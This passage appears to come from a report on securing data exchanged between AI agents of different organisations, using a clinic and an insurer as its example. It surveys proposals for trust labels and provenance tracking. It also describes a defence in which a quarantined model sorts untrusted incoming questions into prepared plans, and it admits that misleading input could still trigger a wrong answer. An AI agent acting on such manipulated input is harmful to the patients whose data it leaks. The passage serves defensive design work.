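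Labels also need a shared meaning. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a way for two organisations to verify each other's agents by exchanging only the public keys behind their certificates. Each keeps its own policy rules and log. The insurer could then confirm that a request came from the clinic, but its software could not interpret a label such as "clinic and insurer only" unless the two had separately agreed on what it meant.

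*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists what such an agreement would have to settle. An organisation needs to decide whose statements about an agent to believe. Both sides need to define types of data the same way and agree on whose records count when something goes wrong. According to the paper, the technical parts exist, but nobody has yet combined them into a workable specification.

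Several proposals would carry more information across a boundary. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) suggests labeling a message's content with its verified source and keeping that label on the content in the receiving agent's memory and on anything derived from it. In *CONTINUITY* (2026), components sign receipts before and after they handle data, so a later check can detect a lost restriction. *SafeFlow* (2026) connects messages, delegated tasks and tool calls in one graph and tracks untrusted data through it. SafeFlow must be able to observe all the agents, which a clinic could arrange for its own agents but not for the insurer's. It also relies partly on a model to assign the labels.

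A detailed label can itself reveal private information. If the clinic sent the insurer a sentence labelled "derived from a prescription", the insurer would learn that a prescription exists. The clinic may therefore have to remove or simplify the label before sending the data, which leaves the next agent with less information about how to protect it.

The clinic doesn't need the insurer's cooperation to protect itself from incoming text. It can label everything from the insurer as untrusted and let a quarantined model sort each question into one of a few types, such as "treatment dates" or "referral", each with a prepared plan. A misleading question could trigger the wrong prepared answer, but not an answer the clinic had never agreed to give. Unusual questions would go to the receptionist.

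Outgoing data is harder to protect. Once Maria Lind's treatment dates reach the insurer's agent, the insurer could ignore the label on them. From then on, the clinic has to rely on its contract with the insurer and on data protection law.
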